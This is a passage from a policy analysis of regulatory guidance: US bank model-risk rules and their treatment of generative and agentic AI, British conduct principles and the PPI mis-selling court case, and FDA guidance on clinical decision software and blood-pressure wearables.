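| Purchased models | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation and contingency plans | Understand the model and monitor it; no mention of contingency plans |
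| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Departing from the guidance | Policies should match "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The new text is more detailed on one subject, materiality, which the 2011 guidance called important without explaining how to assess it. Banks now judge a model's materiality by its exposure (how much business depends on it) and its purpose. If the car lender has $500 billion in assets, its $200 million of car loans are 0.04 percent of the total. It might call the scoring model immaterial and do little more than list it and monitor its performance. An examiner could reply that the model manages credit risk, a purpose the agencies associate with higher risk. The new text also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's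 limitations.

The promise of no supervisory criticism changed little in law, although it looks like the largest concession. The agencies' 2021 rules on guidance already barred them from criticizing banks for not following it. A footnote preserves their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the promise more cautiously, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

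The examination standards that the OCC and FDIC completed in August have since narrowed that remaining power. An $800,000 mistake in car loans would probably not count as a material financial risk at a bank of that size. The OCC may still take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not prompt a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

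The House members got much of what they wanted, including a narrower definition, fewer banks in scope and fewer instructions. They had also urged the agencies to publish any replacement for public comment, but the agencies issued this one in final form, as they had in 2011. The Fed invited feedback afterwards through its website. The agencies said they had drawn on fifteen years of "industry feedback", but without a comment file an outsider can't tell which bank asked for which change, or whether anyone argued against it. The leveraged-loan guidance drew many complaints, but it left a public record of requests and answers.

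### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies put the exclusion in a footnote, explaining only that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other forms of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, remain covered. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for the excluded systems. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had made a similar request with the CFPB in 2021 (CFPB, *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence*). The new request was still only planned when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared on July 9, and there was no sign of it by early December.

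Regulators instead questioned banks privately. In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that these discussions were written and spoken and that officials were "not yet being prescriptive", according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October the questions had become more pointed. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three federal regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

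In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published a list of the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) calls the subject "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI under a recent executive order, and states that the document is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic systems missing from the April guidance. The framework's sixteen components cover matters such as testing, privacy, suppliers and human oversight. Examiners are to look at what a failure could do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, and to put less weight on technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple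 rules-based agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is hard to reconcile with the April guidance, which leaves out simple rule-based software as well as agents.

The OCC says that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they need not assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless says the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for those points, as they did with the answers on leveraged loans in 2014.

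### Restraint or a gap

The technical case for the exclusion is good. The 2011 methods are meant for models that produce estimates, stay the same between reviews and can eventually be checked against events. A language model that drafts letters to customers produces no forecast to back-test. It may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can update it at any time. If regulators had set fixed expectations in April, banks might have worked on the wrong tests. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

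The agencies' stated reason is weaker than this argument. Guidance is supposed to be able to keep up with rapid change, and the agencies promised not to criticize banks for ignoring this guidance. An imperfect first version would have done little harm if the agencies had been ready to revise it. They have a poor record of revision, having left the 2011 text in place for fifteen years, and they may have feared that banks would again treat provisional advice as fixed. Still, less than seven months later, the OCC wrote sixteen components on the same technology and said it would update them regularly.

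The exclusion also covers an area where banks may soon take larger risks. According to the OCC's spring risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions". The OCC report also lists problems with explaining and validating these systems. Suppose the car lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and estimates their chance of default. The 2011 definition would arguably have covered the new system, because the system turns data into a number. If the system only recommended yes or no, the footnote on rigorous controls would still have applied. The April text covers the old statistical model but not its replacement.

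The lender must still follow consumer law and meet its general duty to operate safely. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the same point about banks' responsibilities. But the lender lost advance notice of what a regulator would consider adequate. The OCC's framework has restored part of that notice for the banks the OCC supervises, though the Fed and the FDIC did not join in issuing it.

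Some members of Congress wanted the agencies to do the opposite. A draft bill that House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) posted in January would give regulators a year to clarify, through notice and comment, how model risk guidance applies to AI. The committee's senior Republicans had also asked for public comment on any new guidance, so the parties disagreed more about content than procedure.

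The agencies are using that procedure for third-party risk, another subject of the 2025 letter. They have proposed new non-binding guidance and extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank that rents a language model from an AI company relies on an outside supplier, so this guidance may apply to some systems that the model risk guidance leaves out.

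## British conduct principles and the insurance mis-selling case

American bank regulators eventually promised not to criticise banks for departing from guidance. British financial regulators have been stricter, maintaining for two decades that a bank can follow every detailed rule on a subject and still break the law, because short general principles also bind it. British banks challenged that position in the High Court in 2011, in a dispute over payment protection insurance (PPI), and lost.

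### Principles, rules and guidance in one handbook

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated how British banks and insurers treated their customers. Its handbook opened with eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 6 requires a firm to treat its customers fairly, and Principle 7 requires it to communicate in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading". Both are about as open-ended as the "unreasonable risk" test for pilots, and they bind every authorised firm. Thousands of narrower provisions followed, each with a letter showing its legal force.

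| Type of provision | Example | If a firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle (R) | Treat customers fairly | The regulator can fine or censure the firm, but customers cannot sue |
| Detailed rule (R) | Give the customer a written policy summary before the sale | The regulator can act, and a customer who loses money can sue |
| Evidential rule (E) | Assume that a customer would not have bought the policy if the sale was badly flawed | No penalty in itself, but it counts as evidence that the firm broke another rule |
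| Guidance (G) | Put a copy of the summary beside a display of sealed policy packs | No penalty in itself |

The FSA kept the Principles out of the courts because it wanted to control what they meant rather than have private lawsuits settle the question. British law required it to consult on guidance about its rules much as it would on the rules themselves, unless the matter was urgent.

In 1999 the FSA told a parliamentary committee that regulators had first adopted conduct principles ten years earlier, after the industry complained about the cost of a long and detailed rulebook. Principles let firms choose how to meet a standard, and let the regulator deal with new situations and firms that exploited loopholes. The FSA recognised that firms also needed to predict how it would apply the Principles, and promised to "amplify" them with rules and guidance.

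### How banks sold the insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers loan repayments if, for example, the borrower cannot work. Lenders and brokers sold it alongside loans, in person, by telephone and in writing. Some policies had regular premiums, while others had a single premium, which the lender often added to the loan.

Suppose a man borrows £10,000 over five years at 10 percent interest and buys an insurance policy with a single premium of £2,000. If the bank adds the premium to his loan, he would pay about £550 in interest on it over the five years. After a year he refinances the loan and cancels the policy. He has used a fifth of the cover, so he might expect £1,600 back, but under the policy's terms he gets only £900. Many buyers did not know about terms like this. Some did not know that the insurance was optional, and others could never have claimed on it.

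The FSA took over regulation of insurance sales in 2005. Dissatisfied customers could complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that decides what is "fair and reasonable" and could at that time award up to £100,000. In the year to March 2009 it upheld 89 percent of the PPI complaints it received. In July 2008 its chairman had written to the FSA's chairman that the people complaining were a "tiny fraction" of those entitled to compensation, and that handling complaints one at a time was the wrong way to deal with a systemic problem.

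### The 2010 policy statement and the banks' challenge

After two rounds of consultation, the FSA published its policy statement on PPI complaints on August 10, 2010. It added an evidential rule that if a sale was substantially flawed, the firm had to assume the customer would not otherwise have bought the policy, unless it had evidence to the contrary. The FSA also published an open letter that listed common failings in past sales and linked each to the Principles or to a detailed rule. It issued guidance that could lead firms to compensate customers who had never complained.

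The British Bankers Association (BBA) asked the High Court to declare the statement unlawful. A lender called Nemo, which had sold more than 15,000 policies, supported the challenge. In November 2010, while the case was under way, the FSA clarified that a common failing usually involved a breach but did not prove one, and that firms still had to consider the circumstances of each sale.

Mr Justice Ouseley (2011), in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, rejected the challenge on April 20. The banks first argued that a firm could not owe customers compensation for breaching a Principle if customers could not sue over the breach. The judge replied that the statute barred only court claims. The ombudsman could rely on many things that nobody can sue over, such as codes of practice, and in the judge's view would break the law by ignoring the Principles.

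The second argument was that once the FSA had written detailed rules to put a Principle into effect on a subject, following those rules had to be enough. For refund terms, the detailed rules required a bank selling face to face to hand over a written summary that included any significant limitations, and to tell the customer that it was important to read it. In its open letter the FSA said that the bank might also have to explain a poor refund term aloud, or point it out and give the customer time to read it. A bank that gave the man in the example an accurate summary and told him to read it could therefore have followed the detailed rules and still owe him compensation.

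The judge agreed that this went further than the detailed rules, and held that it was lawful. A Principle would contradict a rule if it required what the rule forbade or forbade what the rule required. The detailed rules did not cover how a salesman should balance a policy's benefits against its drawbacks, so the FSA was adding to them without contradicting them. He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added".

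The judge relied partly on the FSA's aims. It had never tried to write a complete code, the industry had not wanted one, and firms could have designed sales methods to get around it. An FSA official pointed out that no detailed insurance rule stopped a firm from selling PPI to someone it knew could never claim or, in a sale without advice, from charging more for a policy than the policy could ever pay out. The banks answered that Principle 1, on integrity, could still be used in such cases. The judge thought that if Principle 1 reached that far, the banks gained little by excluding the other Principles, and if it did not, their argument left a large gap in regulation.

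The banks' best evidence was a difference in wording. Principle 7 requires clear communication without qualification, but the detailed rule based on it requires only "reasonable steps". The FSA seemed to have little reason to write the softer rule if the stricter Principle still applied. The judge accepted the FSA's explanation that it had softened the rule because customers could sue over it.

The ruling has limits. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a detailed rule. The ombudsman has more freedom and can uphold a complaint even where a Principle and a rule conflict, but must explain the decision. After seeing some typical decisions, the judge said provisionally that the ombudsman's reasons were inadequate if the firms had in fact complied with the detailed rules.

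The banks also argued, unsuccessfully, that the FSA should have used a special statutory procedure for widespread failures. At the time, that procedure needed approval from the Treasury and Parliament. The BBA announced in May that it would not appeal, although it still disagreed with the ruling (*Customer satisfaction*, New Law Journal, 2011).

### What the banks paid

Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gave an early forecast of the cost as £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, and the legal blog InsureReinsure gave one of £1.9 billion to £4.5 billion. Firms eventually paid about £38 billion in refunds and compensation, according to the regulator's running total from January 2011. That is more than eight times the upper end of the higher forecast. Customers had until August 2019 to complain. Not all of the £38 billion resulted from the 2010 statement,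 because a 2014 Supreme Court decision about undisclosed commission led to further claims.

The American leveraged-loan guidance had no measurable effect on lending for about its first twenty months. The FSA's list of failings was no more binding in form, but it interpreted duties that already bound the banks, and any dissatisfied customer could complain to the ombudsman for free that a bank had breached them.

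### Judging old sales by new standards

The industry's main complaint, Retail Banker International reported, was that the FSA and the ombudsman were applying new, consumer-friendly rules to old sales. The FSA replied that the Principles had applied to PPI since 2005 and that it had always said they could require more than the detailed rules did. In 2004, for instance, it had told senior managers to think for themselves about fairness as well as follow the detailed rules. The judge doubted that the policy statement changed the FSA's approach, and saw at most a change of emphasis.

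That is a good answer for the worst sales, because firms didn't need an open letter to know that it was wrong to sell insurance to people who could never claim. It is weaker on refund terms. In 2006 the industry and the FSA agreed that policy summaries would illustrate the effect of these terms. The same year, the ombudsman rejected a complaint because the customer could have found the refund term in both the agreement and the summary. The banks showed the court a later case in which the ombudsman found against the firm even though the summary mentioned the term.

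The court did not decide whether this was fair, because the banks argued only about the meaning of the statute and the rules and did not claim that the FSA had abused its powers or broken a promise to them. The ruling settled that a Principle can add to a detailed rule, but it gave firms little help in predicting what a Principle will add.

### Julia Black on principles-based regulation

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, described several versions of principles-based regulation in a 2008 paper. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* distinguishes a formal version, in which the rulebook contains broad principles, from a substantive one, in which supervisors and firms concentrate on outcomes and leave the methods to management. A regime can have either one without the other. The paper also describes a polycentric version, in which other bodies help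 to decide what the principles mean. The regulation of payment protection insurance (PPI) fits that description, since the ombudsman's decisions shaped the meaning of "fair" at least as much as the Financial Services Authority's rules did.

She also identified seven paradoxes. One is that principles are supposed to give firms flexibility in how they comply, but a firm unsure of what the regulator wants may copy its competitors or choose the most cautious option. Another is that firms will not take principles seriously unless the regulator enforces them, but if it punishes honest misreadings, firms will demand detailed rules and the approach will collapse. The last is that principles-based regulation can build trust between regulator and firm, but does not work well unless they already trust each other.

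PPI went wrong in the last two of these respects. The FSA said it had reminded firms of its standards many times and they were still not applying them when they handled complaints. Some earlier enforcement had led to compensation, but evidently too little to change the industry's behaviour. By the time the FSA acted across the whole market, the trust had gone, and the banks asked a judge to hold them only to the detailed rules.

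By then the financial crisis had damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, wrote that it had taken a "severe battering", though detailed rules "did not fare much better". The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in March 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The Canadian magazine Investment Executive reported that the FSA, a pioneer of the approach, was turning away from it. Even so, the FSA still called itself "a Principles-based regulator" in its 2010 response to the banks, and the Principles stayed in the handbook.

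While others wanted more detailed rules, Ford (2010) argued in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* that principles are dangerous without an effective regulator, which needs enough staff and good access to information. Her argument fits the PPI record better than the view that principles are simply lax. The same Principles did little to protect customers in 2006 but cost the banks billions after 2011, because the FSA and the ombudsman applied them more vigorously.

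### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's conduct work in 2013, later added a stronger principle. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 31, 2023, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, mainly individuals and small businesses. Treating customers fairly partly concerns how a firm behaves, but the new duty also requires the firm to check how its customers fare. Binding rules expand on the duty in four areas: products, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. The FCA published more than a hundred pages of guidance alongside these rules.

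As with the older Principles, customers cannot sue over a breach of the duty. The FCA said the duty would not apply to past conduct, which partly addressed the banks' complaint about hindsight. But on July 31, 2024, it extended the duty to products that firms no longer sell but customers still hold, so a firm may have to reconsider the terms of a policy it sold long ago.

The FCA keeps adding guidance. In *Consumer Duty implementation*, a collection of good practice and areas for improvement, the FCA told firms to close any gaps they found and said it would act against those delivering poor outcomes. In January 2026 it consulted on guidance for applying the duty to cryptocurrency firms, which come under its regulation in October 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consumer duty and cryptoassets FCA guidance consultation*.

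### Guidance in place of AI rules

The FCA has said since 2024 that it will not write rules specifically for AI. It told a parliamentary inquiry that it would "rely on existing frameworks", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. These are chiefly the Consumer Duty and the rules that make named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote in its report of January 20, 2026 that regulators' positions on AI exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Law360's *Lax AI Policy In UK Finance Sector Risks Harm, MPs Warn*.

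The committee mainly asked the FCA for more guidance rather than new rules. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains that the committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to test how firms would cope with market shocks driven by AI.

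Firms disagreed about how far such guidance should go. The industry group TheCityUK told the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance that began the same month, that some of its members wanted non-binding worked examples. Others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules further only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review concluded that the existing principles were a "credible foundation" but that mismatches could emerge as AI becomes more autonomous. It left the Consumer Duty unchanged.

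The FCA published its first response to the committee's request on October 19, 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. The examples cover vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm advised clients to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expect enforcement after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms.

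The FCA met the deadline, but it published examples, which may not be the comprehensive guidance the MPs asked for. The examples create no new duties, but the PPI ruling suggests how they could gain force. A lender whose chatbot leaves out an important loan term may comply with every detailed rule and still breach the Consumer Duty. If a customer complains, the ombudsman must take the regulator's guidance and standards into account. Publishing the examples before complaints accumulate gives firms the warning that banks said they had lacked over PPI, at least for conduct after October 2026.

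A second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on November 24 and set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O’Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026) reported that the regulator wants firms to be open with customers about these systems. For an authorised bank, those expectations rest on the Consumer Duty. An unauthorised technology company does not owe that duty, so the expectations carry much less weight with it unless some other law applies. The FCA has been considering whether to bring general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under its oversight, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

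## American guidance on which health software counts as a medical device

The FCA has little hold over AI companies outside its authority, and the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar difficulty with health software. The FDA can regulate a product as a medical device only if it meets the legal definition. A company may need the FDA's permission to sell a device, but it can sell a product that is not a device without that permission. For much modern software, the only detailed account of what counts as a device is in guidance.

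US law defines a device as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Officials judge intent from what the company says and how it designed and sells the product. A wristband that counts steps to encourage exercise is not a device, but it becomes one if its maker sells it to detect heart failure. Some devices need full approval before sale. For many others, the manufacturer must notify the FDA in advance and obtain clearance. Device makers must also register, meet quality and labelling standards and report injuries. If a company skips a required review, the FDA can pursue seizure of the product, a court order or financial penalties.

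### The four criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another is clinical decision support software, which gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a patient. It is excluded only if it meets four criteria. The examples below come from FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

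| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system | Reads a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan itself |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies | Uses a potassium result from the patient's record | Uses a file of the patient's genetic variants |
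| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition | Gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure with the guidelines and patient data behind them | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without revealing which factors mattered most |

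Software has to meet all four criteria to be excluded from regulation. Criteria 1 and 2 concern the input data, while the much vaguer criteria 3 and 4 concern what a professional does with the result. Congress did not say whether a single answer counts as a "recommendation", or how long a doctor needs to review the reasoning behind it. Congress did let the health secretary bring excluded software back under regulation by issuing a final order, after a comment period, finding that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

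### How the FDA issues guidance

Section 10.115 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) is a binding regulation on how the FDA makes guidance documents. Under it, guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. A company may use a different approach if it complies with the statutes and regulations, and the FDA is willing to discuss alternatives.

The regulation divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a statute, changes that are more than minor, complex science and highly controversial subjects. The FDA generally publishes Level 1 guidance as a draft and takes comments before issuing the final version. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes, which the agency can publish without a draft. Anyone can comment on any guidance at any time, but the FDA need not act on the comments until it next revises the document.

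### Two drafts and the 2022 text

The FDA published its first draft guidance on decision software, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software Guidance*, in December 2017, a year after the statute. It covered software for health professionals, patients and caregivers. A second draft, in September 2019, sorted software into three groups: products that were not devices, devices for which the FDA would not enforce the requirements, and devices it would regulate. The draft relied partly on risk categories from an international forum of device regulators.

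The FDA received 67 sets of comments on the second draft, some asking it to widen the middle group and others to narrow it. In the final text of September 28, 2022, it dropped the group, as the National Law Review noted, along with the risk categories. Arnold & Porter (2022) pointed out that this left no promise of leniency for patient and caregiver software. The statutory exemption does not cover such software either, because criterion 3 mentions only health professionals. Developers had to look for leniency in the FDA's other guidance.

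The FDA also read criterion 3 strictly in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Software could give a doctor a list of options, even a ranked one, but it would fail the criterion if it gave a single specific answer or supported an urgent decision. The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. It thought a doctor who saw one answer was more likely to accept it without considering other information.

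Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute. They had a point about criterion 3, which does not mention the number of options or the time available. Automation bias is a real concern, but it fits better under criterion 4, which concerns whether the doctor relies on the software.

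The 2022 text was also less precise than developers wanted. At the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* webinar in October 2022, Mark Sendak of Duke asked how many hours or days made a decision time-critical, and another participant asked how many separate test results made a "pattern". The FDA's Brendan O'Leary told both that there was no single cut-off. For patterns, he offered the rule of thumb that medical information is what professionals might exchange in a hallway conversation.

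### One heart-risk score under two texts

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The software tells the doctor that the patient has a 12 percent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. The doctor can see the inputs and the studies behind the calculation, and has weeks to think about it.

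Under the 2022 guidance, the software was a device. It met criteria 1 and 2 because it used ordinary readings and test results, and criterion 4 because the doctor could check its reasoning. But it failed criterion 3 because the FDA counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output.

This didn't always mean pre-market review. At the webinar, Sophia Bessias, also of Duke, asked about risk scores that doctors had agreed on, such as a common heart disease score. The FDA's Jessica Paulsen replied that, under separate guidance on mobile apps, the agency already chose not to enforce the requirements for simple calculations in routine clinical use. A score from a published guideline was fairly safe from enforcement, but a company that built a better one with machine learning could not count on the same treatment.

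The FDA's revised guidance of January 6, 2026 still holds that software giving a single specific output fails criterion 3. But the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its first example is the heart-risk score. At a March 11 town hall, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that this policy covers software that gives a single risk score where one score is clinically appropriate.

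If the prediction covered the next 24 hours instead of ten years, the doctor would have to act at once and would have no time to examine its basis. The software would then also fail criterion 4, so the promise would not apply and the software would stay regulated.

| Software | 2022 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk score, ten years | Fails 3; a device | Fails 3; a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
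| Heart-risk score, next 24 hours | Fails 3 and 4; regulated | Fails 3 and 4; regulated |
| Ten-year score that also uses genetic variants of unproven relevance | Fails 1, 2 and 3; regulated | Fails 1, 2 and 3; regulated |
| Matches a patient to an approved cancer drug from the diagnosis and biopsy result | Fails 3; a device | Meets 1, 2 and 3; not a device if it also meets 4 |

The FDA has not made 24 hours a cut-off. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at the town hall that some software predicting harm within 24 hours might still meet criterion 4. More than three years after Sendak's question, developers have a worked example but no numerical cut-off.

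Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) described a significant shift across the FDA's digital health policy. Asked about large language models in March, Deoras said that software using one may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. He did not explain how a developer could show this for a model whose reasoning is hard to trace.

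### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

In its 2016 guidance on wellness products, the FDA said it does not intend to examine low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as sleep trackers. It updated the guidance in 2019 to reflect the Cures Act's exclusion of healthy-lifestyle software. The FDA did not explain in either version how to treat a wristband that estimates blood pressure.

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band. In 2025 its Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. FDA officials met with the company on May 15 and May 27. In a June 2 letter, WHOOP argued that the feature was not for diagnosing or treating disease, and that the statute's healthy-lifestyle exclusion covered it in any case.

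The FDA rejected both arguments in a warning letter of July 14, 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It reasoned that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the company's disclaimers. It had cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices although their labels did not mention a diagnosis. It also objected to WHOOP's gauge, which marked a target range in green, yellow and orange, and noted that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

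The FDA added that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if its purpose were acceptable, because it was not low-risk. A falsely low reading might reassure a person with high blood pressure. If a doctor's cuff then showed a high reading, patient and doctor might both blame nerves at the clinic. Treatment could come late or never, and the FDA listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible results.

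WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, replied publicly that tools that support healthy lifestyles without diagnosing disease are not medical devices. He saw no reason to treat blood pressure differently from heart rate, according to Athletech News' *FDA Warns Whoop on Blood Pressure, CEO Says Not Backing Down*. In August the company said it would not switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). JD Supra's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* reported that the standoff lasted until January, with WHOOP's claims on its website and the warning letter on the FDA's.

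The FDA published *General Wellness* (2026) on January 6, 2026, the same day as the decision-software revision. Non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now count as wellness products, but they must not be intended for diagnosis or treatment, stand in for an authorised device or prompt specific medical action. If they display numbers like those a clinic would use, the manufacturer must have validated those numbers. One new example is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) observed that the guidance departed from the position in the warning letter.

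Under the new text, a product loses its wellness status if its maker describes it as "medical or clinical grade". WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade" insights in 2025, but it changed the feature and its labelling. On June 17, 2026, in *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the FDA closed the case, writing that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified product. The FDA did not describe the changes.

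### Who asked for the change

The warning letter lists the two May meetings between WHOOP and the government about the product's legal status. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) reports that in late June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and named WHOOP among the devices. Ahmed had recently met Kennedy when the warning letter arrived, according to a news item reposted on a blog as *Breaking News* (2025). The ALFA Institute, an advocacy group, described a roundtable at which Kennedy praised blood-pressure data from wearables to about a dozen technology leaders, including Ahmed.

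These contacts show that WHOOP had access to the head of the FDA's parent department and that he liked its product, but not that he or the company asked for the new wording. The FDA had sent its warning letter despite his enthusiasm, so its staff evidently did not think his remarks settled the matter.

The FDA sought no public comment before issuing either document, so, as with the banks' 2026 model risk guidance, outsiders cannot see who asked for which change. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called this unusual because the changes were more than minor. The FDA recorded its January revisions to the decision-software text as Level 2, and officials said at the March town hall that the updates to criterion 1 did not fundamentally change their understanding of it. That description fits some edits, such as the clarification that routine vital signs from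 separate visits do not usually form a pattern, but it does not fit a new enforcement policy for single answers or an official reversal on blood pressure within six months. Eurofins' *Regulatory must reads* described the use of Level 2 for substantial changes as a notable shift at the FDA's device centre in early 2026.

### A new reading or a promise not to enforce

The FDA loosened its policy in two legally different ways, one of which was to change its reading of the statute for cancer-drug software. In 2022 it said that software identifying a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a diagnosis and biopsy failed criterion 3 of the statutory exclusion. In 2026 it said that software telling a doctor that a patient falls within the approved population for such a drug meets the criterion. If the new reading is right, Congress excluded this software from device regulation in 2016, and its developer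 has no device duties. A later FDA could return to the old reading, but since *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept it.

The FDA kept its reading of the law, under which the heart-risk score is a device, but announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it chose not to enforce a requirement that may legally apply. The score's developer is therefore relying on the agency's present intentions, and a later FDA could withdraw the policy without changing its view of the law. Congress has written some FDA device policies into statute, including those on cybersecurity and planned software changes, but not this one.

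The wellness guidance combines statutory exclusion with enforcement discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the statute excludes software that encourages general health and has no link to disease from the definition of a medical device. Physical products with the same purpose, and any product that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, depend on enforcement discretion. WHOOP's close-out letter also follows the enforcement-discretion approach. The FDA did not withdraw its finding that the original feature was a device or say whether the modified feature is one. Now that the case is closed, it is unlikely to lead to a court ruling on whether a blood-pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic.

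### Speed and safety

The FDA made its 2026 revisions quickly. After the Cures Act, it took nearly six years to issue its first final guidance on decision software, which was heavily criticized despite two rounds of comment. It reversed its position on blood-pressure wearables in less than six months. Its January 6 guidance on decision software still mentioned urgent decisions under criterion 3 by mistake, so it published a corrected version on January 29. Outside readers might have caught the mistake earlier in a draft.

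The best safety arguments against the changes are in the FDA's own earlier documents. In 2022 the agency warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options. In the 2026 guidance, the FDA still explains automation bias and still treats urgency as making it worse, but it removed the warning about single answers without giving a reason there. The FDA would presumably reply that criterion 4 still requires that the doctor be able to check the answer. That protects patients if busy doctors do check, which the guidance cannot ensure.

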